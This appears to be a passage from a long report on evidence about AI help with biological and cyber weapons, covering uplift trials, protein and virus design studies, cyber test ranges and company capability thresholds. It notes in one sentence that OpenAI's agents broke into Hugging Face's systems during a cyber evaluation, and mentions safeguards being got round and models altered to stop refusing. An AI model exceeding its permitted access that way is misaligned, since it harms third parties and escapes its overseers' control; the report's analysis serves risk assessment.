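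The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their work. Heavier users were not significantly better at growing cells, so using AI more doesn't seem to have been enough. All the participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, but a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

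### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices much more when they worked on biology problems at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did longer programming tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

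| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Physical tasks in a laboratory | Written questions and programming |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on a task |
| Success means | A physical sample that passes a test | A correct answer |
| AI's role | Advising the person who does the work | Advising, or supplying the whole answer |
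| Estimated uplift | 1.42 times for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two results are compatible because people use the AI differently in each. Someone answering a written question can copy the model's answer, so the score largely reflects how accurate the model is. In the laboratory, a person has to act on the model's advice, and may misunderstand it or carry it out badly.

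Even on tasks done at a computer, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, which is better than the experts but only about half what the latest models score by themselves. Part of that difference is because the latest models are better than those the novices had. The rest is probably because novices chose badly between conflicting answers, or trusted their own judgement when the model was right.

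Mistakes also do less damage on a written test, where a wrong answer loses the marks for one question and does not affect the next. In a laboratory, choosing the wrong material can ruin every later step, and the mistake may take days to discover.

The factor is large partly because the novices could do so little without help. If it held for the virology test, people with only the internet would have scored about 7%, so AI would have added about 21 percentage points. In growing cells, the group with AI led by about 13 points, but the starting point was 55%, so even a 100% success rate would have been less than double. The studies differ less in percentage points than in their headline factors, although the laboratory trial found no comparable gain in completing the three core tasks.

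### What about newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest evidence is a 2026 planning trial in which Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans for a catastrophic scenario, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. The result suggests that newer models help experts plan, but the trial didn't test whether they help beginners make anything.

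METR (2026), which had a researcher on the Active Site team, says laboratory trials are scarce more because few people can organise them well than because of their cost. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of full attention, including time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. METR expects the next trial to be quicker because researchers now know how to run one. But the models in the first trial were at least six months old when its results came out, and a new trial would probably face the same delay.

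### How many people would try?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries less about the average novice than about the rare person who wants to kill. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he warns that AI could give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. He thinks there may be many of them, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He also fears that AI will help people who already have expertise do even more damage.

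His argument relies on AI changing who can carry out a biological attack. Until now, few people with either the motive or the skill have had both. If AI supplied the skill, people with only the motive might be able to attack.

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, doubts that there are many such people. He told Transformer that terrorism is uncommon because most people don't want to do it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that AI can supply the skill so easily. He told Hindustan Times that putting genetic material into cells does not reliably produce a virus, and that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed. The laboratory trial supports his view for mid-2025 models. Newer models do much better on written tests of troubleshooting, so his argument may be weaker for them.

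The uplift trials can't settle the dispute between Amodei and Manheim. They measure how often people succeed when they try, but not how many try, because the researchers recruited and paid everyone who took part. Suppose ten people a year would make a serious attempt without AI, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, one would succeed every ten years. If AI multiplied their chances by 1.42, one would succeed about every seven years. If AI also persuaded ten times as many people to try, more than one would succeed each year, mostly because of the additional attempts, which no trial has measured.

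In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked people seeking dangerous biological help from its models. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article about AI and biological weapons, reports that the company acknowledged that users had asked how to make dangerous pathogens, but also that many scientists think existing safeguards are good enough.

The five cases show that such requests happen and that Anthropic's safeguards catch some of them. They are not evidence of uplift, because the safeguards stopped the people before anyone could see whether the AI's help would have worked. A request also reveals little about whether the person had a laboratory, the materials or the patience to continue after a failed experiment.

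Five blocked cases also don't show how many people got through. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from mid-2025 models despite the models' safeguards. But the participants were answering test questions, which may look more innocent than an attacker's requests, and developers have since strengthened their safeguards. Someone Anthropic blocks can also switch to an open model, which anyone can download and alter so that it no longer refuses, and no company could count those attempts.

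## Can AI systems invent new biological threats or new technologies?

Inventing a new threat takes an idea that nobody has written down. The GPT-6.2 system card, which OpenAI published on 17 November 2026, describes the most direct test of whether an AI model can produce such ideas, an exercise with two pandemic experts. More evidence comes from harmless work such as designing proteins and proving theorems, where researchers can publish a model's results and debate how original they are.

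### Two experts and a secret report

According to the passages of the card that Turner quotes, the experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and tried to get it to reveal sensitive, unpublished information about existing and new threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist looking for a dangerous idea to pursue. In their internal report, they concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

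Leading specialists are the right people to judge whether an idea is new, and because the safeguards were off, refusals probably don't explain the result. Their verdict is reasonable evidence that this model does not readily give original threats to a beginner, but much weaker evidence about how far it is from being able to do so. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outsiders can't check what the experts counted as creative. The verdict also doesn't show whether human biologists would have done better in the same exercise.

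Tests with few attempts could also miss a rare success. If a model produced a worthwhile new idea in 1% of attempts, testers who made 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of never seeing one. An attacker with more time could make thousands of attempts, but would have to recognise the few good ideas among the bad ones, and a beginner probably couldn't.

The kind of user the experts imitated matters too. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), the biologist Kevin Esvelt suggested that the ability to reveal new threats could develop in four stages:

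1. The model cannot reason correctly about a new threat, even when an expert who already knows about it asks the right questions.
2. The model can reason about the threat, but only with that expert's guidance.
3. The model can reveal the threat to an expert who did not know about it.
4. The model can reveal the threat to someone with no expertise.

Esvelt tested two models on a danger that scientists had identified but not yet made public. When one of those scientists wrote the prompts, the larger model reasoned about the danger correctly, but the smaller one still failed. Biologists who did not know about the danger got no clear benefit from the larger model. The study was very small and covered only one threat, but it shows a limit of OpenAI's exercise, which imitated users with no expertise. OpenAI's Critical threshold is partly about helping experts, and a model could do badly with vague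 prompts and still give an expert the missing piece of an idea.

In slides on the California State Assembly's website, which cite Esvelt's paper, a speaker claims to have seen a model design a new toxin with a higher expected lethality than any natural one, using a biological fact the speaker had not known. An expected lethality is much weaker evidence than a laboratory result, and a fact that surprises one scientist may be familiar to another. The claim is still a reason to repeat OpenAI's exercise with experts who guide the model as well as they can.

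### Three tests of scientific originality

The system card also describes three exploratory tests that use harmless science to measure parts of invention. One of them, Bio-Probe, tests whether a model can tell which ideas are worth an experiment. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. The model gets the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis.

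A model that made good predictions about which ideas would work would make up for some of biology's slow feedback, even if it came up with no ideas itself. If a scientist has N ideas, k of them work, and the scientist tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt (N + 1) / (k + 1). With 20 ideas, two of which work, that is the seventh attempt. If a model could rule out nine of the bad ideas, 11 would remain and the first success would come on average at the fourth attempt. At a month for each experiment, that would save an average of three months.

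Twenty-one results are too few to measure this ability precisely. If each result supplies one yes-or-no question, random guessing would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a model would need to score roughly 15 before luck became an unlikely explanation. But a model that is right 70% of the time would reach 15 in only about 55% of such tests.

A model also needs to distinguish its reliable predictions from its unreliable ones. *SciPredict*, another test of this kind, found that leading models predict experimental results about as accurately as human experts but are poor at making this distinction. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability estimates, shows why this matters. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A model that assigns 90% to every prediction but is right 60% of the time scores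 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. This is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%, which requires no knowledge of biology.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) discusses tests based on unpublished experiments as a better guide than tests of what a model knows. It compares them to the protein structure prediction competition at which AlphaFold excelled.

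EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can devise and program a new method for making predictions in computational biology, on subjects such as enzyme function and protein stability. The method is scored for accuracy on results the model has not seen, and its novelty is graded separately. Both scores matter because it is easy to produce a strange method that fails or a standard method that works. OpenAI uses the test as a stand-in for open-ended creativity, which could lead to dangerous research that nobody has anticipated. A computer can check accuracy, but novelty is harder to grade because the grader has to recognise an old idea under a new name.

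The third test, Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory, assesses whether a model can complete a project. Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment to confirm its first findings, with no guidance once a run had started. Because the evaluators set the goal and assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, success would be better evidence that a model can run a project than that it can choose an original one.

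Astra's results in biology do not suggest a sudden leap in originality. According to thezvi, the card shows small net progress since GPT-6 Astra on the tests aimed at the Critical level, although Sequitur found large improvements in its simulation. OpenAI said at the launch that it believed Astra was the world's best model for scientists, citing, among other results, a nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer. The company's claim and the experts' verdict can both be true, because that test gives the model a defined task, while the experts let the model decide what was worth trying.

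### Proteins from a general-purpose model

A week after the launch, OpenAI published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, on proteins designed by its GPT-6 models. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) describes the main laboratory experiment. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a minibinder, a small protein that sticks to a larger one, should attach. The model wrote code that generated shapes for the minibinders. A specialised model then proposed their sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Onava, OpenAI's research partner, tested 322 candidates, and 35 bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another.

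GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself in a second experiment and redesigned existing antibodies in others.

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Starting point | How many bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of minibinders | Five targets, with the place to attach marked | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| Sequences of minibinders | Three new shapes | 14 of 107 (13%) |
| Sequences of minibinders | Known minibinders for three targets | 109 of 189 (58%) |
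| Binding loops of small antibodies | Six existing antibodies | 128 of 182 (70%) |
| Fragments of therapeutic antibodies | Five existing antibodies | 179 of 272 (66%) |

The model did much better when it started from known minibinders than from new shapes. With new shapes, only about one candidate in eight or nine bound to its target. Success also varied widely by target. Among the new sequences based on known minibinders, 85% of those designed for one target bound to it, compared with 14% for another.

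Specialised models have higher reported success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, exceeded GPT-6.2's 11% in its original study. According to GEN Edge's *Protein Biology World Model to Address Disease*, between 36% and 88% of the minibinders from a newer specialised model, made by the research organisation Biohub, bound to their targets. Biohub also used five targets and said the computer search took days instead of months.

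These rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them, as well as on how good the designs are. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs, 50 of which would bind. A laboratory that tests a random sample should see a success rate of about 5%. If software first discards most of the bad designs, keeping 60% of those that would bind and 5% of those that wouldn't, the laboratory would receive about 30 good designs and 48 bad ones. Its success rate would then be about 39%, even though the model had produced the same 1,000 designs.

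The general-purpose models did better in OpenAI's computer tests. In a preliminary analysis of 30 design problems, 43.7% of the designs from the company's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But such tests rely on predictions of how a protein will fold, and a design that passes can still fail in the laboratory.

Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which relays a report in *Nature*. OpenAI counters that GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences for the same new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. This makes simple copying less likely, but the model may still have combined patterns from protein families in its training data. The article also describes a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at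 the company Phylo, in which Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did. Memorisation is a weaker explanation there because Claude's training data probably contained less about those proteins.

Binding is also only a first step. Kasanmascheff points out in *GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. Researchers would still have to find out whether the proteins bind to anything else, how stable they are and what effects they have. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told *Nature* that the work proves the approach is possible but that key stages still need specialised systems.

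The experiments are good evidence that a general-purpose model can produce new designs, but weaker evidence that it can conceive new ideas, because people chose the targets and, in the main experiment, where each protein should attach. The pandemic experts gave Astra no such predefined problem. A model could therefore be fairly good at designing what somebody asks for but poor at thinking of a new threat.

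General-purpose models may become better designers without extra training in biology. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that only approved organisations can use. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra but is less likely to refuse requests. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version. OpenAI ran the test itself and used the largest reasoning budget it tried, so ordinary users might see a smaller improvement.

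### Tools built for biology and chemistry

Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on biological data, that propose molecules, proteins or genomes. Similar tools exist for drug chemistry. In the 2022 paper *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with their company's model, which normally helped them avoid toxic molecules. When they made it look for toxicity instead, it proposed, in under six hours, about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new.

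The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity was only predicted. Many might have been impossible to make, unstable or less toxic than the model estimated. But the experiment shows that a computer can suggest new chemical threats without anything like general intelligence. The researchers supplied the goal, and the model only had to search for molecules that met it, a much narrower task than the one the pandemic experts gave Astra.

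In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies judged that existing AI tools could design relatively simple molecules such as toxins, and might help people modify known pathogens, but could not design a new virus from scratch. A virus's parts have to work together for it to enter a cell, copy itself and spread. The Academies did not think suitable data existed to train a model to design one.

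Later that year, Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had written complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The researchers used models that learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. They tested around 300 of the genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

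The result weakens, but does not refute, the claim that AI can only make small changes to existing biology. King and colleagues used a well-studied natural virus as a template, and its genome is tiny compared with those of most living things. The new viruses differed substantially from natural ones but kept the same general plan. Designing a pathogen unlike anything in nature would be much harder, because there would be no template to work from and fewer examples to learn from.

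A modified version of a known pathogen could still count as a novel threat under a developer's policy if nobody had made it before and existing defences worked badly against it. The view that AI tools only modify biology is therefore a good reason to doubt that they will soon invent an entirely new organism, but a weaker reason to dismiss novel threats.

There is little direct evidence on how much biological AI tools would help an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, examined the threat from both these tools and chatbots, and found that existing studies were at an early stage. The distinction between chatbots and biological tools is also becoming less useful, since a general-purpose model can operate specialised tools for someone who doesn't know how to use them. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol did well at running protein-design software.

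### Mathematics, an enzyme and cheaper proteins

The strongest evidence that AI can invent comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

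Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. Even with a computer-checked proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In November, thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, which he had not yet covered in detail.

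Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the idea is new or important. Only experts in the field can judge that, and they will need a long time to read 722 manuscripts. The number of manuscripts is therefore better evidence of the model's speed than of its originality.

Originality is also disputed in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article in *The New York Times*, researchers in Copenhagen objected that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude. If they are right, the discovery could still be real, but Claude's part in it could be much smaller than the announcement suggested. A record of what information Claude had before each of its suggestions would help settle how much it contributed,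 and further experiments on the enzyme could not replace that record.

The division of work between AI and people was more clearly documented in a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed experiments on producing proteins outside living cells, an automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports a 40% fall in production cost. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, notes that the project involved more than 36,000 experiments and that AI did not account for all of the improvement.

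Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World that GPT-5 had anticipated one improvement from a scientific preprint before the model had access to the text. This is some evidence of original reasoning, because human experts also considered the idea worth publishing. The big reduction in cost came later, when the team gave GPT-5 the best published method, internet access and better materials all at once, so nobody can say how much of the reduction came from the model's own ideas.

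### Does invention come first where checking is cheap?

OpenAI thinks that how easily ideas can be checked explains much of this pattern. Its *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* observes that progress has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can test ideas rigorously without physical experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise attributes slower progress in biology to its dependence on laboratory work.

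Quick checks help during training, because developers can reward the model for correct answers many times over. They also help afterwards, because a computer can discard the model's bad ideas. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is right. A computer that checks one idea per second will get through all 1,000 in about 17 minutes. If each check takes a month and only one can run at a time, checking them all will take more than 83 years.

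A laboratory that could test all 1,000 at once would need only a month. This may be why AI has succeeded in biology mostly where laboratories can run many quick tests, such as checking whether a protein binds, whether a virus kills bacteria or how much protein a mixture produces. Computer security also offers quick feedback. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK AI Security Institute saw both models form and test their own hypotheses while attacking a simulated network.

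| Claimed invention | How people check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | A computer verifies each step | Whether the idea is new or important |
| A protein that binds to a target | A laboratory measures binding | Whether it has a useful effect |
| A virus that infects bacteria | Researchers grow it on bacteria | How different it is from natural viruses |
| A new enzyme system | Biologists run experiments and search earlier work | How much the AI contributed |
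| A new biological threat | Experts judge the idea on paper | Whether it would work |

There are other possible explanations. Companies have put much effort into training models for mathematics and programming. Publicized successes may also give a misleading picture, because a mathematician can announce a checked proof within days, while a biologist may spend years confirming a good suggestion. Some of the best biological ideas from 2026 models could still be unconfirmed.

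Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking models for original ideas in harmless areas of biology that have similar amounts of published research but differ in how quickly ideas can be tested.

A new pathogen would be among the hardest inventions to check. Harmless substitutes and simulations can answer some questions about it, but nobody could confirm that it spread from person to person without infecting people. An AI model would therefore have to get much of the design right without the many trials that helped with proteins and proofs. With better predictions it might need fewer experiments, so a model that did very well on a larger version of Bio-Probe would be a stronger warning sign than one that had proved hundreds more theorems.

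## Why have cyber weapons come within reach before biological ones?

A cyber weapon is a program that breaks into a computer system or damages it. An AI model can write one and test it on a copy of the target, often getting a result within seconds. Every stage, including the attack, happens on a computer, so the model doesn't need materials, a laboratory or people to do physical work.

Quick feedback matters most in a long attack, where one uncorrected mistake can waste all the earlier work. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 96.3% of the time. With no chance to retry, it would complete about 30% of its attacks. If it noticed each failure at once and could retry that step once with the same odds, it would complete about 96%. A biologist can also repeat a failed step, but may need days to notice the failure and weeks to redo the work.

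### From High to Critical in seven months

AI was already improving quickly at hacking in 2025. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant exploits a security flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. It had treated its strongest models as High in biology since July 2025, so it applied that level to biology before cybersecurity.

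In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as small and weakly defended. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. That version also beat a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

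Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good, a standard statistical test gives about an 18% chance that the later one would lead by this much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, stayed at the High level. It could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

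### What the Critical level requires

Security researchers call a flaw that a program's makers don't know about a zero-day, and a program that takes advantage of a flaw an exploit. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human involved
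- devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

Cyber and biological weapons both require something new. A zero-day is strictly a discovery, because the flaw was already in the code, but the exploit is closer to an invention, because somebody has to build it. Running the exploit shows whether it works.

Many zero-days are familiar kinds of programming mistake in unfamiliar places, so a model can find one without having a very original idea. OpenAI's Critical level in biology involves a highly dangerous threat that nobody has made before, or a complete production cycle in the physical world. That probably requires more originality or more physical work than the Critical level in cybersecurity. Devising a new strategy of cyberattack is closer to conceiving a new biological threat than finding a zero-day is.

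OpenAI based its decision on tests and expert judgement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but information about those flaws may have been in its training data. The company therefore built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on those, the model found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits.

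In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in security, to selected customers. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026)). Mozilla had checked the same code with help from earlier AI models. OpenAI also claimed exploits for 588 unknown flaws in Linux, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes little independent verification. The Firefox claim is better supported because Mozilla rated the flaws itself and has released fixes for many of them.

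### The results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. On recently disclosed browser flaws, the model took control of the test computer in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae.

The security company Irregular tested both models for OpenAI and found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including a popular mobile operating system. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had reported the same limit for the earlier model.

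AISI's latest test, Zero Energy, came two weeks after the system card and simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it, did not deliberately leave a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth.

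| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Zero Energy, completed runs | None succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Irregular: short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% | – |
| Irregular: short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | – |
| Irregular: short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | – |
| OpenAI: recently disclosed browser flaws | – | 31.5% | 53.5% |

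GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The bigger change was in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The evidence on how much the newer model improved is mixed. thezvi notes that Irregular's results show no gain over GPT-6 Astra, but he thinks the tests as a whole show a moderate one. This may be partly because GPT-6 Astra already had perfect scores on some kinds of task, which left no room for improvement.

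### Do test ranges overstate the danger?

A test range is a simulated network built for practising attacks, and success there may overstate how well a model would do against an organisation defending itself. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits AISI acknowledged. Some of the usual security features were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations depend on.

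A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside. According to Mathur, AISI's next version of the range will test starting points both inside and outside the network.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so an ordinary user would get much less help than AISI did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

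AISI replies that its results are a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on them. It also observed new behaviour that suggests the models can do more than the test showed. Peter Haigh works for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results are neither proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation nor evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

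The objection is convincing for organisations with a good security team. Irregular's results support it, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than the model before it. The objection is much weaker for an organisation with old software and nobody monitoring its systems.

Some of the evidence comes from real systems rather than test ranges. The flaws in Firefox were in a browser that millions of people use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be doing a cyber evaluation. This shows that AI models can compromise a real company, though one break-in isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

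### How much does fast feedback explain?

In Zero Energy, the models tested their own hypotheses and repaired their own tools, much as a scientist does. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. If an experiment on a network takes a minute, a model can be wrong hundreds of times in a 15-hour run and still finish. This fast feedback helps explain how a model can do original work in software without especially good judgement.

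Quick feedback doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Sol attacked the same network and could learn from its mistakes just as quickly, so the newer models must have been better at choosing what to try or at using what they learned. Quick feedback also doesn't explain the 15 unsolved challenges, since a failed attack on a fully protected computer is usually obvious straight away. Feedback helps a model only if some of its guesses are right or the results show when it is getting closer.

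Retrying helps only if the model can succeed on a flaw it has already failed to exploit. If each attempt on a browser flaw had an independent 53.5% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. But if the model always succeeds on about half of the flaws and always fails on the rest, extra attempts add nothing.

Attackers can also learn much more about software than about an organism. The source code of Firefox and Linux is public, so a model can read a complete description of how they work and trace a failure to the line that caused it. Biologists can read an organism's whole genome, but they don't know what every part does, and a failed experiment may leave no sign of the cause.

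| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can test on | Often an exact copy of the program | Cells, animals or simulations that stand in for people |
| How long a test takes | Often seconds or minutes | Often days or weeks |
| What a failure reveals | Often the exact point where the program stopped | Often only that the experiment failed |
| What another attempt requires | Computer time | Materials, equipment and more waiting |

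Differences in training are another likely cause. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber extra training in finding and exploiting flaws, and says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even counting only the tasks Astra did not refuse. The company's model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as Astra and differs mainly in refusing less. Biology may therefore be behind partly because developers have put less effort into training models for it, especially for the dangerous parts.

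Hacking tasks with slow feedback would help separate these explanations. An attacker who has to stay hidden in a network for months gets little feedback, because defenders don't reveal what they have noticed. If models keep getting better at finding flaws but not at staying hidden, that would be evidence that feedback matters more than training in security as a whole. Irregular's evasion scores fit this pattern, but one pair of scores is weak evidence.

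### Could automated laboratories close the gap?

An automated laboratory could give biology a similar cycle of trial and error, as in the project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply. Robots can also work through the night and record every step, so it is easier to find out why an experiment failed.

Robots can run many biology experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow much faster. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments at a time and each round takes three days. It would complete about 120,000 experiments in a year, but the model could use the results of one round to plan the next only about 120 times. A model attacking software could do this 120 times in two hours if each test took a minute.

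Running a thousand experiments in parallel is very useful for choosing between a thousand versions of a protein, but much less useful when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in a long attack on a network or the development of a complicated organism.

Automation also can't provide a realistic target for testing. A hacker can rehearse on an exact copy of a program as often as necessary, but a laboratory can't reproduce a human population. The faster cycle would therefore help AI design the parts of a biological weapon more than it would help predict whether the whole weapon would work.

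The owners of automated laboratories can also check what a customer wants to make and refuse the order, while someone testing an exploit on their own computer doesn't need anyone's permission.

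## Where do companies and governments set the thresholds, and who disputes them?

Companies set most of the thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, in policies they write and revise themselves. Governments have mainly decided which kinds of harm the companies must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. They differ on how to treat novel weapons and on whether persuasion needs a threshold.

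### The wording in force

The table puts the three companies' current definitions into simpler words. OpenAI's date from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used these levels to rate GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's from the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2.

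| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or producing a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | Not stated |
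| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and using a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
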